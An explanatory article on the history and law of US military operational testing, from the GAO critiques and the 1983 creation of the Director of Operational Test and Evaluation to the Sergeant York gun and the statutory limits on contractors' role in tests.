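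GAO found that the services generally set adequate objectives for their tests, but most of the 13 systems lacked adequate test plans, and most testing was late. Test reports were usually adequate as documents, but poor planning and testing reduced their value. Officials did not have complete and valid results when they had to make their decisions.

The original objectives for the Navy's DE-1052 destroyer escorts, for example, covered the equipment on board but not whether a whole ship could perform its mission. The Navy later added an operational appraisal, but it would build many of the ships first. A Navy official told GAO that an earlier appraisal would have delayed construction, and that the fleet needed the ships.

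GAO also cast some doubt on the panel's favorable view of developmental testing. The engineers may have tested competently, as the panel believed, but the services often ordered weapons before the engineers had finished. All three services had long-standing policies that essentially required them to complete engineering tests before production, but all three often waived this requirement. Most, if not all, of the major weapons the Army had recently bought had gone into production under such a waiver.

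The Director of Defense Research and Engineering replied that policies issued since May 1970 would correct these deficiencies, but cautioned that change would take time. GAO wanted tighter control over waivers. It also wanted the testing agency to write a short summary for every level of management, which officials could comment on but not change.

### The new service agencies

The Navy already had the kind of agency Packard wanted. The Army created its Operational Test and Evaluation Agency during a reorganization in 1972 and 1973, well after the deadline. In *Army Test and Evaluation Revisited*, an Army War College study, Cannon, Crittenden and Woods (1974) found that the agency at first worked through an Army staff office and reported directly to the Chief of Staff only when the Army abolished that office.

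The agency also managed the operational tests of only 51 systems, including all 24 major ones, while the Training and Doctrine Command handled about 160 others. The developer's test command still employed about 14,000 of the roughly 18,000 people in Army testing. Cannon and colleagues recommended moving that command's test boards, which had long run the Army's trials with ordinary soldiers, to the new agency so that it could do all the operational testing.

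The Air Force took longest, opening the Air Force Test and Evaluation Center in January 1974, two and a half years after Packard's deadline and about 16 years after it had given up its previous independent test command.

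## Why did Congress act in 1983?

Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation because weapons were still going into production without realistic field tests, and because the Pentagon's reports to Congress often left out bad results. Most of the evidence before the Senate in June 1983 concerned the military's own decisions. Some senators also worried about testing by contractors, but that was a smaller part of the case.

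By 1983, Packard's reforms were more than ten years old. Each service had its own operational test agency, and the Secretary's office had a Director of Defense Test and Evaluation, who still answered to the official in charge of developing weapons. On June 23, 1983, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs held a hearing on how well operational testing worked and on S. 1170, a bill to create an independent director.

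Frank Conahan, who headed GAO's national security division, told the committee in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983) that testing had improved since the early 1970s but still had serious problems.

### Testing without a realistic enemy

Testers in peacetime have to imitate the enemy. They use threat simulators, which reproduce the signals of enemy radars and jammers, and aerial targets, which stand in for enemy aircraft and missiles. Conahan gave the committee figures, drawn from the Pentagon's own planning document, for the share of potential threats that American simulators could imitate in 1981:

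| Type of threat | Share simulated |
|---|---|
| Surface-to-air missile radars | 61% |
| Antiaircraft artillery radars | 60% |
| Infrared systems | 50% |
| Early warning and ground-controlled intercept radars | 34% |
| Airborne intercept radars | 27% |
| Ground-based jammers | 14% |
| Shipborne jammers | 0% |
| Airborne jammers | 0% |

Airborne jammers had existed for years, but the services had no way to simulate them and no plans to develop one. A new radar could therefore pass all its tests without facing a realistic imitation of an enemy jamming aircraft.

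This shortage affected tests of the B-52 bomber's new offensive avionics, a multibillion-dollar set of electronics for use with air-launched cruise missiles. Officials approved the system for production in July 1979, eleven months before its operational testing began. When the tests started, the Air Force had only a few of the simulators it needed, and some of those malfunctioned and gave invalid results. The Air Force continued the tests anyway because it was eager to replace the old equipment and had set a one-year limit.

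The Air Force's test report acknowledged the gaps and recommended filling them with computer simulations and models, but the test manager told GAO that the ones needed were not available. He also said he could not satisfy himself that the avionics could counter the threat. The Air Force deployed the system anyway and planned to make any necessary changes later.

The Navy was about to deploy the cruiser *Ticonderoga* without showing that its Aegis air defense system could stop a supersonic missile flying just above the waves. No American target could imitate such a missile. The Air Force likewise had no target that flew like the fast, high-altitude aircraft a new air-to-air missile would have to shoot down.

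On the day of the hearing, GAO published *Better Planning and Management of Threat Simulators and Aerial Targets Is Crucial* (1983), which attributed these shortages to poor planning, awkward organization, weak support from managers and inadequate intelligence about enemy weapons. For example, the test facility for the EF-111A, a radar-jamming aircraft, learned what the tests would require only four months before they were due to begin. It could not get the equipment in time, so the aircraft received only limited testing.

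In the Navy, one office developed both electronic warfare equipment and the equipment for testing it. GAO warned that arrangements like this often forced developers to choose between delaying a weapon and delaying the simulator that would test it. A former head of the Navy's electronic warfare division told GAO that the emphasis was on deploying systems first and testing them afterward.

GAO accepted that safety and environmental concerns legitimately limited some tests. But the government was responsible for most of the shortage because it had not planned or paid for enough equipment.

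### Going ahead despite the results

GAO found in 1978 that the Army put off critical tests of a radar, a fire direction system and an air defense system until production units were available. Officials needed those tests to decide whether to begin low-rate production.

The Navy's independent test force evaluated the F/A-18 fighter as an attack plane in 1982, before the decision on full production. It found deficiencies, including inadequate range, and recommended against approving the aircraft for service use. The Navy recommended full production that December anyway, because it believed it had corrected or would correct the problems.

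Conahan did not say how many of the problems the Navy had already fixed, so the decision may have been reasonable. Still, the Navy was free to ignore the test force's advice, even though the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's staff had admired the force's independence in 1970.

In 1981 and again in 1983, GAO reported that performance limitations severely reduced the effectiveness of the conventional land-attack version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. According to the commander of American forces in the Pacific, the missile needed substantial modifications to be effective against most of his command's targets. The manufacturer had produced 44 by the end of 1982, and the Navy planned to resume production in 1985. GAO recommended buying no more until the Navy demonstrated that the missile was effective.

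Conahan said these were not isolated cases. The Army had gone ahead with the Pershing II and Patriot missiles, the M-1 tank and the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun after tests had identified major problems in each. He blamed "enormous pressures" to begin production from a program's national priority, the enemy threat, long lead times and special interest groups. GAO was also finding that the Army's evaluations were too weak to counter project managers' advocacy for their programs.

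Meanwhile, the Pentagon was trying to buy weapons faster. Only one initiative in its Acquisition Improvement Program dealt with testing, and it covered only early funding for test hardware. Conahan feared that several other initiatives, including plans to overlap development with production, would leave less time and money for tests.

### What the data sheets left out

Congress had tried to stay informed about operational testing through the 1971 law, which required reports that the Pentagon sent as Congressional Data Sheets. Each sheet was supposed to describe the operational tests completed so far and those due before the main production contract, and to explain any expected delays.

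GAO complained in 1979 that the sheets needed to be more accurate and complete. The Pentagon made some improvements, but GAO found significant problems again in 1980. For the 1983 hearing it looked at 14 selected sheets and found several more omissions:

- **Bradley Fighting Vehicle:** The sheet did not mention the limits imposed by the vehicle's deficient armor, or its lack of internal space for troops.
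- **F/A-18:** The sheet ignored the limited range that the Navy's testers had identified.
- **Tomahawk:** The section on operational tests did not give the number of flights, the number of failures or the reasons for them. The sheet also overstated the accuracy the missile had demonstrated with a conventional warhead.
- **High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile:** The sheet did not identify known shortcomings in the missile's performance.
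- **Sergeant York:** The Army's operational testers had identified several limitations, including susceptibility to electronic noise, and the sheet mentioned none of them.

These examples show that reports to Congress could omit a bad result even after independent testers had recorded it. A member of Congress who relied on the F/A-18's sheet would not have learned of the range problem while deciding whether to fund the aircraft. GAO selected these sheets and called its review limited, so the examples do not establish how common such omissions were.

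### Were contractors to blame?

Conahan's cases fall into four groups, and some weapons belong in more than one:

| What went wrong | Examples | Who was mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Tests not done before the decision | B-52 avionics; the Army's radar, fire direction and air defense systems | The services and senior Pentagon officials |
| Tests done unrealistically | B-52 avionics, Aegis | The services and the Pentagon, which had not provided enough simulators and targets |
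| Results overruled or outweighed | F/A-18, Tomahawk, Pershing II, Patriot, M-1, Sergeant York | The Navy and the Army |
| Results left out of reports to Congress | Bradley, F/A-18, Tomahawk, High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile, Sergeant York | The Pentagon |

In prepared testimony covering about 15 weapon systems, Conahan did not attribute any of these failures to a contractor's data. This is only weak evidence that the contractors' data were sound, because GAO was mainly examining the government's test equipment, decisions and reports. Contractors may also have been among the special interest groups he mentioned, but the government made the final choice in every case he described.

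Other critics did raise the issue of contractors. In his opening statement, Senator William Roth, a Delaware Republican and a leading supporter of the bill, listed it first among the reasons tests were inadequate. Roth said that contractors and their employees ran some operational tests. He thought skilled technicians were a poor substitute for a typical soldier, and pointed out that the testers' jobs and profits depended on production going ahead. The defense procurement blog Acquisition Talk reprints a long extract from the statement.

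Roth then criticized the test facilities and the lack of money. He said he was bothered most that a weapon program "creates a momentum of its own". Contractors contributed to this momentum, but so did the Pentagon officers and civilians whose reputations depended on the program.

In testimony to Congress, the Pentagon's deputy inspector general also criticized its reliance on contractors, its unrealistic tests, and the overlap between development and testing. This account comes from *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*, an article by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has long defended the Director's office.

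Later accounts tend to give contractors a larger role. The POGO article quotes the defense analyst Winslow Wheeler, who wrote that the bill would prevent manufacturers from designing or scoring the tests. Wheeler also wanted to stop a weapon's advocates from writing the test reports, which is closer to the problem Conahan described.

In a 1995 Senate speech, David Pryor, the Arkansas Democrat who had led the effort to pass the law, warned that repeal would bring back the conflict of interest of "students grading their own exams" (Pryor, 1995, *Operational Test and Evaluation*). Supporters of the law often used this phrase, which is easy to misread as referring to contractors.

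In 1983, a senior congressional staff member compared the Defense Department to students who write and grade their own exams. Asman (1983) quotes the remark in *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation that criticizes how the Pentagon was organized. The existing test director had little real authority and reported to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who was also responsible for developing weapons.

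*Public Law 98-94* (1983) addressed this conflict inside the Pentagon by making the Director and the Director's staff independent of the Under Secretary and of everyone else in the department responsible for research and development. The section that created the office does not mention contractors.

GAO examined the new office five years later. In *Weapons Testing*, Chelimsky (1988) similarly told a House panel that Congress had acted because it was concerned about tests that were not thorough or realistic, and about incomplete and inaccurate information.

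Some accounts trace the law to a few notorious weapons. Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter in August from members of Congress that named the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York among the scandals that led to the law. But the Army itself caused much of the M16's trouble by changing the gunpowder, and Conahan mentioned the Sergeant York only briefly.

### Delay, cost and duplication

The main objection to the bill was that another office would slow weapons purchases, which already took too long. Asman replied that an independent office would delay only weapons that did not work, which the Pentagon should not buy anyway. He overstated his case, because a good weapon like the Navy's A-6 would also have to wait for testing and the test report.

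Roth answered more carefully, agreeing that moving quickly had many benefits as long as someone independent checked what a weapon could do. Conahan said that GAO had long supported better operational testing even when it delayed a program, because a faulty weapon could need an expensive redesign or refit after it reached the forces. He did not estimate how much the bill would change schedules or costs.

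According to POGO, the defense industry and its allies in Congress also argued that independent testing would make weapons much more expensive. POGO has campaigned against that argument for years, so it may not present the industry's case at its strongest.

Asman, who supported the bill, acknowledged that rigorous tests required expensive facilities, simulators, ammunition and prototypes, and wrote that programs often took money from testing to cover overruns elsewhere. Asman wanted Congress to set aside funds specifically for testing and to be willing to cancel weapons that failed. Without these commitments, a new office could object to a missing jammer simulator but do little else about it.

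Opponents could also question the need for another Pentagon test office. The Department of Defense pointed out in its report on operational testing in fiscal year 1983 that every service already had an independent test agency. Defense officials had told GAO that the department's testing was adequate and that existing policies dealt with the problems the auditors had found.

GAO answered that those policies had not been fully effective. It also noted that the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering had admitted to Congress in March 1983 that both simulators and aerial targets were deficient. The F/A-18 was another reason to doubt that the service agencies were enough. The Navy's testers had done their job, but the data sheet for Congress left out what they found about the aircraft's range.

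Conahan suggested a simpler way to deal with omissions like that one, in which the service test agencies might, in some circumstances, report directly to the Secretary and perhaps to congressional committees. He supported the aims of S. 1170 and wanted a stronger test office under the Secretary, but he called the proposed Director only "one way to accomplish the job". GAO had not studied how the department should organize its testing.

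Direct reporting would have got the F/A-18 results to Congress at little cost. It would have helped less with the B-52, whose testers knew they lacked simulators but had to finish within a year. Someone outside the Air Force would have needed the authority to call the test inadequate.

### How the bill became law

The bill grew out of a wider campaign to change how the Pentagon bought weapons. In 1981 Senator Gary Hart, a liberal Democrat, and Representative William Whitehurst, a conservative Republican, started the Congressional Military Reform Caucus with staff from Congress and the Pentagon. It eventually had more than 150 members. POGO says one of the caucus's early discussions was about testing weapons in realistic conditions before paying for production.

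Pryor and three Republicans (Roth, Nancy Kassebaum of Kansas and Charles Grassley of Iowa) led the effort in the Senate. The Congressional Record's index lists Grassley as a cosponsor on June 29, six days after the hearing. The bill eventually had 22 cosponsors from both parties. John Tower, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, strongly opposed it.

Pryor attached the proposal to S. 675, the bill that authorized defense spending for the coming year. The Senate approved his amendment on July 14 by 91 votes to 5 (Voteview, 1983).

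Senators probably felt less strongly about testing than the size of that majority suggests. *A Bad Idea for Testing* (1983), an editorial in the trade magazine Aviation Week later that month, described independent testing as an idea that had circulated among a small group in Congress. It said Senate leaders accepted the idea as a compromise, "at least for the moment", because they wanted to pass the defense bill before the August recess and save the money for the MX nuclear missile.

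As the article's title suggests, the magazine disliked the proposal and had reason to play down its support. If 22 senators had sponsored the bill, that support went beyond a small group. But a bargain over the MX would help explain how an amendment that Tower opposed could pass with only five votes against it.

The version of the proposal Conahan described to the committee would have let the Director prescribe how the services organized their operational testing. Congress left that power out of the final law, so the services kept control of their test agencies. The Director received authority over testing policy and the approval of test plans.

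The Senate agreed to the final defense bill on September 13 by 83 votes to 8, and the House did so two days later by 266 to 152, according to Voteview's Senate and House records. Both chambers were voting on the whole defense authorization, so these totals are weak evidence of support for the new office.

The bill became Public Law 98-94 on September 24, 1983, and its provisions on the Director took effect on November 1. As Chelimsky noted, the office had no permanent director until April 1985.

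## What can the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation do?

The Director can block an operational test until its plan is adequate, and the Pentagon must wait for the Director's report before it orders full production of a major weapon. But the Director cannot stop the Pentagon from buying a weapon that fails, because that decision belongs to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, which provides the money.

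### Appointment and access to the Secretary

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the President appoints the Director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. As a civilian, the Director does not depend for promotion on the services whose weapons the office judges. The President may dismiss the Director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons.

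The 1983 law had the Director report directly to the Secretary, without review or approval by anyone else. Congress deleted that provision in November 1993, and for more than ten months the section did not guarantee direct access. In October 1994, Congress added the present wording, which lets the Director communicate views to the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary without anyone else's approval.

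The Director can see any Pentagon record the job requires and send observers to tests and the preparations for them. The office must also have "sufficient" professional staff, but that standard is vague and did not prevent deep cuts in 2025.

### Approving the test plan

The Director must approve the test plan, including its funding, in writing before operational testing of a major program can begin. The Director also decides how many articles the program must buy for the test. For smaller programs, the service's operational test agency sets the number, but the Director can designate a smaller program as major, which brings it under the rules for major programs.

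GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a review of the office's work on 13 weapons, gives an example of what this power can achieve. The original test plan for the LPD-17, a ship built to land troops, consisted of steaming at sea and operating some landing craft. The Director insisted on full-scale assault operations with landing craft, aircraft, ground equipment and troops.

### The production gate

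A major weapon program cannot go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed its initial operational test and the Director has issued a report. The test cannot consist only of computer modeling, simulation or a study of documents. The report gives the Director's opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

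A bad report has no automatic consequence. The Secretary can cancel the weapon, send it back for redesign and another test, or buy it anyway.

The report therefore gives the Director the power to inform, but not to veto, though people sometimes overstate this power. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) describes the law as requiring the Director to report that adequate tests had confirmed a weapon's effectiveness, but the law requires only an opinion on whether they did. GAO's 1997 review correctly states that the Director cannot ensure that only weapons proven in operational tests reach full production.

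The Director's findings can still change a decision. The congressional committees read the same text as the Secretary, so the department can no longer leave out a bad result the way it did in the data sheets of the early 1980s. A Secretary who goes ahead despite a bad result has to defend that choice to the committees, which control the budget.

The Director's power to approve test plans is closer to a veto. A weapon cannot enter full production without a test, and the test cannot start without an approved plan, so the Director can hold up the program by withholding approval. But this power covers only the quality of the test. Once the weapon has been adequately tested, the Director has no further approval to withhold and is required by law to submit a report.

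The gate also allows the Pentagon to use a weapon, or buy a limited number, before the final production decision. Since 2006 the Director has had to report on such a weapon as soon as practicable, but the report comes after the decision to use or buy it.

The Director must send an annual report to Congress and the Pentagon's leaders at the same time, by January 31. It covers the year's operational tests and the money and facilities available for them. The service secretaries may comment on the report, but the Director sets the deadline for comments and can publish without them. In 2016 Congress gave the report an expiry date, which it extended twice and then removed in December 2021.

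Congress has added to the Director's powers and duties many times since 1983:

| Year | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| 1983 | Civilian Director; approval of test plans; access to records; report before full production; annual report |
| 1986 | Completed operational test before full production; live-fire tests; limits on contractors' part in operational tests |
| 1987 | Ban on giving the Director responsibility for developmental testing, apart from advice |
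| 1989 | Authority over the number of test articles |
| 1994 | Monitoring of live-fire tests; present wording on access to the Secretary |
| 2002 | Annual review of waivers from testing requirements |
| 2006 | Report on weapons used or bought before the full production decision |
| 2008 | Access to the Missile Defense Agency's tests and data |
| 2018 | Prompt access to data about the computer models used in testing |

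### Why the services still run the tests

The Department of Defense's directive of April 1984 put the new law into effect and left the services' independent test agencies to run the tests. The Director was to use existing facilities wherever feasible, to avoid duplication and make the tests as realistic as possible. The directive also gave the Director a permanent seat on the council that reviewed major weapons purchases.

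The services already had the ranges, aircraft and troops that field tests need. More than 100 systems were in some phase of operational testing in fiscal year 1983, according to the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation Report FY 1983*, the new office's first annual report. The office would have needed a far larger staff and its own troops to run all those tests itself.

This arrangement gives the Secretary a second opinion from someone who did not conduct the test. Its weakness is that the Director has to rely on data other people collect. Good analysis cannot make up for a test that was too short or lacked a realistic enemy, so the Director needs a say in planning the test.

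### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was an early trial of this arrangement. It was a radar-directed antiaircraft gun on a tank chassis, meant to protect Army units near the front from helicopters and attack aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 for $4.04 billion.

The program began in February 1977, and the Army hoped to field the gun in about six and a half years. The Army had Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics build competing prototypes from proven components, with little supervision. Army officials held two-day design reviews at each company every quarter and otherwise relied on the companies' reports. The companies had to meet 12 requirements and could trade away 43 others to save money. Ford, for example, left out night vision.

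Both prototypes were less mature than the Army had expected when tests began in 1980, and both showed numerous faults. Ford won the contract in May 1981. The contract included three fixed-price production options that the Army could take up at yearly intervals, regardless of how the gun performed.

A check test that ended in January 1982 did not show that Ford had corrected all the faults, but the Army ordered the first 50 guns that May. The Army also planned a seven-month test of reliability and durability. After three attempts to show that the prototype was ready for production, the Army's test agencies judged it unsuitable for testing and gave up. The project manager and Ford then ran a smaller version of the test themselves.

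In January 1983 GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* urged the Army to confirm the gun's reliability before exercising the next contract option. The Army ordered another 96 guns that fiscal year. The two orders had a combined target price of about $789 million.

The Army's operational testers tested one improved prototype in June and July 1983 but had it for only 11 days. They did not fire live ammunition at aerial targets because no available drone could represent the threat. They also had only eight tracking devices for up to 15 participants, so they could not accurately determine the gun's position relative to attacking aircraft.

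Ford's own tests showed problems with the gun. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told the Senate that Ford considered 18 of 26 contract specifications met in tests of the first production gun. The unresolved items included the gun's reaction time and its chance of hitting an aircraft that was not maneuvering. The Army checked ten other characteristics, and the gun passed five. The Army's analysts still told GAO that they were generally pleased.

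That summer, the Army tested three production guns for five days at the Secretary's direction. The crews worked well despite little training, and the guns hit moving targets. But they had trouble keeping up with M60 tanks, performed poorly against jamming at longer distances, and were unreliable. Ford maintained and repaired the guns and processed the data. GAO considered the results inconclusive because the conditions were unrealistic and the sample was small.

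### What Congress was not told

Besides the gun's susceptibility to electronic noise, Connor found another omission in the data sheets the Pentagon gave Congress. The Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles to test the gun's reliability and durability. It fired about 3,600, and the gun traveled less than 300 miles because it broke down often. In the data sheet, the Pentagon reported only that the Army had conducted fewer events than planned.

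Some of this may not have been deliberate. Several Army groups tested the gun and reported separately, and nobody was responsible for interpreting the results as a whole. The Army had started a pilot program in which its operational test agency would combine the results.

The new office did not immediately fill the gap. The public version of its first annual report described the limits of the 1983 Sergeant York test in some detail but, by policy, did not discuss any weapon's performance.

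### One test, four evaluations

In September 1984 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger postponed further production until the Army had finished more tests. According to Time magazine, Congress then approved money on the condition that Weinberger certify that the gun met the performance specifications in its contract.

The Army tested the gun against those specifications between December 1984 and May 1985. The gun met 141 of the 163 tested, or about 86 percent. Army evaluators considered seven of the shortfalls particularly significant. For example, the system that powered and aimed the gun ran for 36 hours between failures instead of the required 260.

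From April to June 1985 the Army also tested the gun in simulated combat, comparing it with the older Vulcan gun it was due to replace. The Army's training command had set the standard in advance: the force under the Sergeant York's protection had to lose 27 to 36 percent less to air attack than a force with the Vulcan. The testers completed 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each, and four groups evaluated the results:

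| Evaluator | Approach | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Army experimentation center | Gave most weight to over 1,200 opportunities to engage aircraft | Ineffective |
| Army operational test agency | Used the loss standard but excluded trials in which the aircraft posed no threat | Met the standard, but was too often out of service |
| Office of the Secretary of the Army | Used the trial results | Significantly better than the Vulcan, with some faults to correct |
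| The Director | Reviewed the same data | Better than the Vulcan, but ineffective and unsuitable |

The evaluators disagreed partly because asking whether the Sergeant York was better than its predecessor is different from asking whether it could protect the troops. Helicopters could attack from beyond the gun's range, and friendly forces suffered heavy losses. The Army itself accepted that the gun was ineffective against hovering helicopters.

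The suitability results left less room for dispute. The Army required the gun to be available 90 percent of the time, but it was available at most 64 percent. The Army's test agency estimated that including delays for supplies and administration would have lowered the figure to 33 percent.

The Army's conclusions became more favorable as the evaluation moved up the hierarchy. The Defense Department told GAO that this description was misleading, because the first evaluation was never meant to be final and the later ones used additional and more valid results. That may explain some of the change, but GAO found that the final Army evaluation failed to recognize the limitations of the loss standard, which the Army's test agency had acknowledged.

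Five days before Weinberger canceled the program, senior Army officials argued against an abrupt halt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986). Weinberger canceled it on August 27, 1985, after Ford had delivered 64 guns. He said the improvement over existing weapons was marginal and "not worth the additional cost", and that stopping would save $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). The Pentagon had already spent $1.8 billion, according to Time's *Son of the Sergeant York*.

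Ford's warranty could not have solved the problem, because Ford did not guarantee that the gun would perform well in an operational test. The warranty was unusually broad and covered design faults, but only if the gun missed its contract specifications in a developmental test.

### How much did the new office contribute?

Jack Krings, the first Director, called the gun "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces during simulated combat". Weinberger accepted his evaluation over the Army's official position, so the office mattered to the final decision. Without Krings, the most senior evaluation of the test might have been the Army's favorable one.

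But others had already slowed the program. In early 1984 the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering told the Army not to take up the third production option until it had solid test results, and ordered a realistic operational test. Congress had just separated operational testing from his post. Weinberger's postponement also came before Krings took office in April 1985, the month the decisive test began.

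The Army planned and ran that test, and its experimentation center also found the gun ineffective. The new production gate did not stop the program, because the Pentagon had decided to produce the gun before the 1983 law passed. The office's main contribution was to give the Secretary an independent assessment of the Army's data when he was already prepared to listen.

An independent report would have been more useful earlier. The Army had ordered 146 guns, almost a quarter of the planned total, before it tested the gun under realistic battle conditions. GAO warned that the new law would not necessarily prevent a repeat, because it applied to full production, not the first, smaller orders. GAO wanted accelerated programs to identify major weaknesses before any production began.

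### Live-fire testing

Soldiers operate the equipment in an operational test, so testers cannot use real shells to find out whether they would survive a hit. In October 1986 Congress added a separate requirement for **live-fire testing**, which examines what happens when a weapon hits its target.

If a vehicle or aircraft is designed to protect its users, testers fire at it with munitions it would likely face in combat. It must carry its normal load of fuel, explosives and other dangerous materials, because these may burn or explode when it is hit. The testers focus mainly on how many users would be hurt. They also fire missiles and major munitions at realistic targets to see how much damage they do.

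The U.S. Code requires these tests to take place early enough for engineers to correct the design before full production. The Secretary can waive them by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must explain how the department will evaluate the weapon instead. One alternative is to fire at individual components and combine the results with modeling and combat data.

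The Director has monitored live-fire testing since 1994 and covers it in the annual report, but the law requires the Secretary of Defense, not the Director, to report the results to Congress.

### Programs outside the gate

The alternative pathway that Congress required in December 2025 removes the mandatory initial operational test. It also prevents the Director from requiring programs to follow a particular test plan or get approval before testing, according to the text reproduced by PolicyRisk.

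In exchange, the Director gets unrestricted access to the raw test data and evaluates it throughout the program's life, instead of mainly at the end. The annual report must summarize how adequate the data plans are, how quickly programs are learning from their tests and what risks remain. The Director can therefore still report on these programs but can no longer stop an inadequate test before it starts.

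## May a weapon's maker take part in its operational test?

Employees of the company that makes a major weapon may take part in its required operational test only by doing work they will also do when the weapon goes into combat. Separate rules limit which outside firms can advise the Director and which can help decide how to judge the results. All these rules are in section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which was section 2399 until 2022.

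| Rule | Exception | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| The system contractor's employees may not be involved in conducting the test | Work they will also do in combat | 1986; exception added in 1987 |
| The Director may not hire a firm for advice on testing a system it helped develop, produce or test | Written waiver by the Director | 1989 |
| A firm that helped develop, produce or test a system may not help set the criteria for evaluating it | Firms that only tested it for the government | 1989; exception added in 1992, reworded in 1994 |
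| An assessment based only on models, simulations or documents does not count as the required test | None | 1989 |

### The contractor's employees

Congress passed the first rule on contractor involvement in 1986, in the same section as the live-fire requirement. The original text, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Live Fire Test Legislation*, barred anyone who worked for the system contractor from being "involved in the conduct" of the operational test, with no exceptions. Congress did not state its reasons in the law, but it had recent grounds for concern. Senator Roth had complained in 1983 that contractors ran some operational tests, and Ford had repaired the Sergeant York guns and processed the data during one of the Army's trials.

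When the military relies on company technicians in the field, an absolute ban forces soldiers to do work in the test that nobody expects them to do in war. Just over a year later, in *Public Law 100-180* (1987), Congress added the exception. The ban no longer applied "to the extent that" the Secretary of Defense planned for the contractor's employees to help operate, maintain and support the system in combat. The act gives no reason for the change, but Congress most likely wanted realistic tests.

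In *Public Law 101-189* (1989), Congress moved the ban to a new section on operational testing. The old section had let the President suspend any of its provisions during war or mobilization. The new section had no such clause and gave nobody the power to waive the ban.

### Who advises the Director?

The Director's office has always been small and has bought much of its expertise. GAO reported in December 1990 that the office spent $31.2 million of its $34.8 million budget for fiscal years 1987 to 1989, about 90 percent, on contractors. Private companies received $18.5 million of this, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a privately run, government-funded research center, received $12.5 million.

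A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on this spending in June 1989 and found that some of the private companies were assessing tests of weapons they had helped to develop. It also warned of indirect conflicts, in which a firm might assess a weapon made by another company it did business with.

Five months later, Congress barred the Director from buying "advisory and assistance services" on a system's testing from anyone who had taken part in developing, producing or testing it. According to GAO testimony that June, the Pentagon used a similar term broadly, for outside help with policy, decisions, management or the operation of weapons. The bar covers firms that worked directly for the military or for another defense contractor.

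The Director can waive this bar by finding in writing that there are enough safeguards to keep the firm impartial. The Pentagon's Inspector General cannot block a waiver but must review each one and assess it in a semiannual report. The Director must also describe each waiver in the annual report to Congress, and so has to defend it in public. A small office may need these waivers, since some of the people who best understand a complicated radar will have worked on it.

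The 1989 law still allowed the Director to hire private firms that had not worked on the weapon, but in March 1990 the office stopped using private companies and relied on the Institute alone. GAO approved because the Institute had no commercial interest in weapons and could not work for the services that bought them.

But GAO also found possible conflicts at the Institute. Three of its 51 consultants had assessed operational tests for defense programs they had earlier been involved in. One had studied the need for the LHX, a planned Army helicopter, for a private company that later prepared a proposal for one of the winning developers. The Institute knew about the consultants' earlier work but did not tell the Director, because it saw no conflict.

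The Institute also worked for other officials under the Secretary of Defense. In three cases it helped the acquisition chief compare candidate weapons and helped the Director with operational testing of the same weapons. On an Army air defense system, its staff did essentially the same work for the developmental testing office as for the Director.

GAO had no basis for concluding that the consultants' past work had affected their advice. It recommended that the Institute disclose possible conflicts so that the Director could deal with them. GAO recorded that the Institute had disclosure procedures by May 1991. The Institute would also update its records on consultants every two years and keep researchers from working on systems where they had a previous conflict.

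### Who decides what counts as a failure?

The imaginary radio's measured reliability depended on whether a muddy connector counted as a failure. A company that could choose the definition could improve the result without touching the radios. The 1989 law therefore bars a contractor that helped develop, produce or test a system from being involved "in any way" in setting the criteria for data collection, performance assessment or evaluation. The Director cannot waive this rule.

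As first written, the rule also excluded firms whose only previous work on the system was helping the government test it. In 1992 Congress exempted contractors that had taken part "solely as a representative of" the government. In 1994 it changed those words to "solely in testing for" the government. The notes in the U.S. Code do not explain either change, but the second version looks narrower. A firm that had helped a program office supervise development might have qualified under the 1992 wording but would not now.

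The exemption does not apply to the rule about advising the Director. A firm that had only tested the radio for the Army could help write the criteria for its operational test, but it would need a waiver to advise the Director on the same radio.

### Three hard cases

A technician from the radio's manufacturer can legally repair broken radios during the trial if the Army plans to have company technicians do the same repairs in combat. If the technicians will work only in a repair shop behind the lines, they can do that in the test too, but they can't accompany the infantry to clean connectors. They also can't decide which breakdowns count as failures, because that is not operation, maintenance or support. In practice, repairing radios and judging failures can overlap, since a technician's repair log may be the best record of why a radio stopped working.

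The exception also depends on the Pentagon's own plans, so a program office with an unreliable radio could plan to use more company technicians in combat and then bring them to the test. But it would have to budget for those technicians, and the evaluators could count the radio's dependence on them against its suitability.

In the second case, a company that made the radio's battery wants to analyze the test data. Whether it may do so depends partly on who hires it. The Director would need a waiver to hire it, because it worked on the radio for another defense contractor. The Army's test agency would not need that waiver, since the requirement covers only the Director's contracts. The ban on the contractor's employees may not apply either. It refers to "the contractor for the system being tested", which probably means the radio's manufacturer and not its suppliers.

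The rule on criteria does apply, but its wording can be read two ways. The narrow reading lets the battery company process the data as long as someone else has set the criteria. The broader reading also keeps the company out of the performance assessment and the evaluation. The broader reading is safer for the Army, because deciding whether a dead battery was caused by the battery or by the soldier is close to setting a criterion, and a company analyst would be making that decision about the company's own product.

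In the third case, the Army tests a mission-planning program that runs on its maker's computers. Soldiers send it questions from the field, and the company's engineers can see every one. The ban would apply only if the program was part of a major weapon system. Even then, the engineers could keep the computers running, as long as they would also do so in wartime.

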